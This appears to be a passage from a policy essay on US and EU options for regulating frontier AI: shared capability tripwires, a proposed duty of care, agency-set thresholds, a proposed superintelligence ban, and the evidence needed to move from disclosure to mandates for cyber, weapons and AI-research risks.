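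For automated AI research, the proposed tripwire is a model that speeds up AI progress to at least five times the trend rate for at least three months. That would produce 15 months of progress in three, a gain of a year. Doubling the pace would take a year to produce the same gain, which is roughly how the paper reconciles OpenAI's threshold with Anthropic's. But a regulator would learn that a model had crossed the tripwire only after the developer had gained that year, so the measure is better for checking companies' claims than for early warning.

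No law makes these thresholds binding. The paper suggests enforcing them through the EU's Code of Practice or a successor to SB 53.

### A duty of care

In September 2026, Senate negotiators discussed an approach that needs no tripwires. Developers would owe a duty of care, a legal obligation to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reported that the government could also block the release of unsafe models, that companies could challenge those decisions in federal court, and that states could not enforce their own laws on some of the same risks. According to *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026), the commerce secretary could demand proof of reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test models.

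A duty of care doesn't go out of date when models change, and a company can't satisfy it by writing a weaker framework. But nobody has defined what "reasonable" means. A court would probably look first at what other developers do, which would again let companies set the standard. American courts are not bound by industry custom, though. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for having no working radios to receive storm warnings, even though most tugs had none, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Tripwires published by a safety institute would give judges a better guide than custom.

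The talks then stalled. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bill the following week. Four days later, President Trump said existing powers were adequate. On 29 September, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks were at a standstill. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, said any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election. On 7 October, the committee's top Democrat, Maria Cantwell, released her own principles, which include a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). The negotiators do not appear to have published an agreed text since.

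### Agency thresholds and a ban

An agency could set tripwires and update them without new legislation. The FRONTIER Act comes closest to this, since its Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks. However, the agency might do nothing or give in to the companies it regulates. A statute can limit both problems by requiring the agency to publish its evidence and to set or reject a threshold for each risk by a fixed date.

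Companies may also benefit from written thresholds. When the Commerce Department suspended Fable 5, Anthropic had no public threshold it could have used to anticipate the decision. A government that can already stop a model is choosing whether developers learn its rule before or after it acts.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Sanders and Representative Casar introduced in September 2026, goes furthest. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The traits work as tripwires, but a developer could not respond to them by adding protections, so a badly defined trait would do more damage here than in any other proposal. The magazine *Reason* argued in November that the list would cover AI that people already use. Supporters would reply that no adequate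 protection against superintelligence exists, so a law that let developers proceed by adding protections would be misleading. The same month, Casar gave priority to a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

| Option | Who sets the tripwire | What the developer must do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common thresholds | Researchers propose it, and a regulator would have to adopt it | Add safeguards when a model passes the shared test | Research proposal |
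| Duty of care | Nobody in advance | Take reasonable precautions and prove it on request | Talks stalled in September, with no agreed bill since, as far as is known |
| Agency thresholds | An official, under powers from Congress | Meet minimum requirements that the official can update | FRONTIER Act, not law |
| Ban | Congress, through a list of traits | Not build the system | Introduced, not law |

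These options can work together. A duty of care could cover risks that nobody can measure yet, while an agency could set thresholds for risks that testers can measure. The ban is harder to combine with the others because it rests on the view that developers should never reach the point where protections would matter.

### When to move from disclosure to a mandate

A legislature can specify in its disclosure law what evidence would later justify a mandate. An agency would report every year on whether this standard of evidence had been met for each capability, and once it had, the agency would gain the power to set a tripwire for that capability. If the standard was still unmet after two years, the agency would have to identify who was responsible for the delay and propose a temporary rule, so that companies could not postpone regulation by refusing to run the necessary tests.

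#### Cyberattacks

A tripwire is nearly ready. The agency should fix one when:

- two testers independent of the developers have run the same simulated attack on the same models, with the same computing budget, and got similar results (Mythos Preview's published score rose from three in ten to six in ten between reports, so one set of results isn't enough);
- outside testers have measured how often banned users get past identity checks and filters;
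- the test still separates dangerous models from others. Once every leading model passes it, the law should simply require the protections for all of them.

#### Weapons advice to non-experts

A legislature could already require developers of closed models to maintain filters and have outsiders test them, unless they can show that a model falls well short of the danger. OpenAI and Anthropic have worked this way since 2025. Before fixing an exact tripwire, the agency should wait until:

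- researchers have used one published method to test whether novices can complete a full, harmless equivalent of the task, with models from at least two companies and with margins of error;
- experts have published estimates of how much AI helps at each physical stage;
- the legislature has decided what to do about open-weight models, whose users can remove any filter. Karnofsky thought some risks might justify restrictions on closed models without justifying the loss of open ones.

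#### Novel weapons

Disclosure should continue for now, because the companies' own wording has been unstable. A tripwire would be ready when:

- separate panels of experts, given the same evidence about a model, usually agree on whether it has crossed the line;
- Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all publish a threshold at this level, together with the test they use for it;
- at least one developer has shown outside reviewers protections that hold up against well-funded teams of specialists.

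#### Automated AI research

Nobody knows which protections would be enough at this threshold, so the first mandate should require prompt notice to the government and access for outside reviewers. The agency could go on to require a delay when:

- developers report the pace of their research using a common measure and a fixed baseline year;
- that measure gives warning before the acceleration has happened, for example by tracking how much research AI completes without help;
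- security experts confirm that a developer could achieve the required protection of its weights within a stated time, so that the delay would have an end;
- the rule would bind every developer close to the threshold, including those that would treat a competitor's delay as an opportunity.
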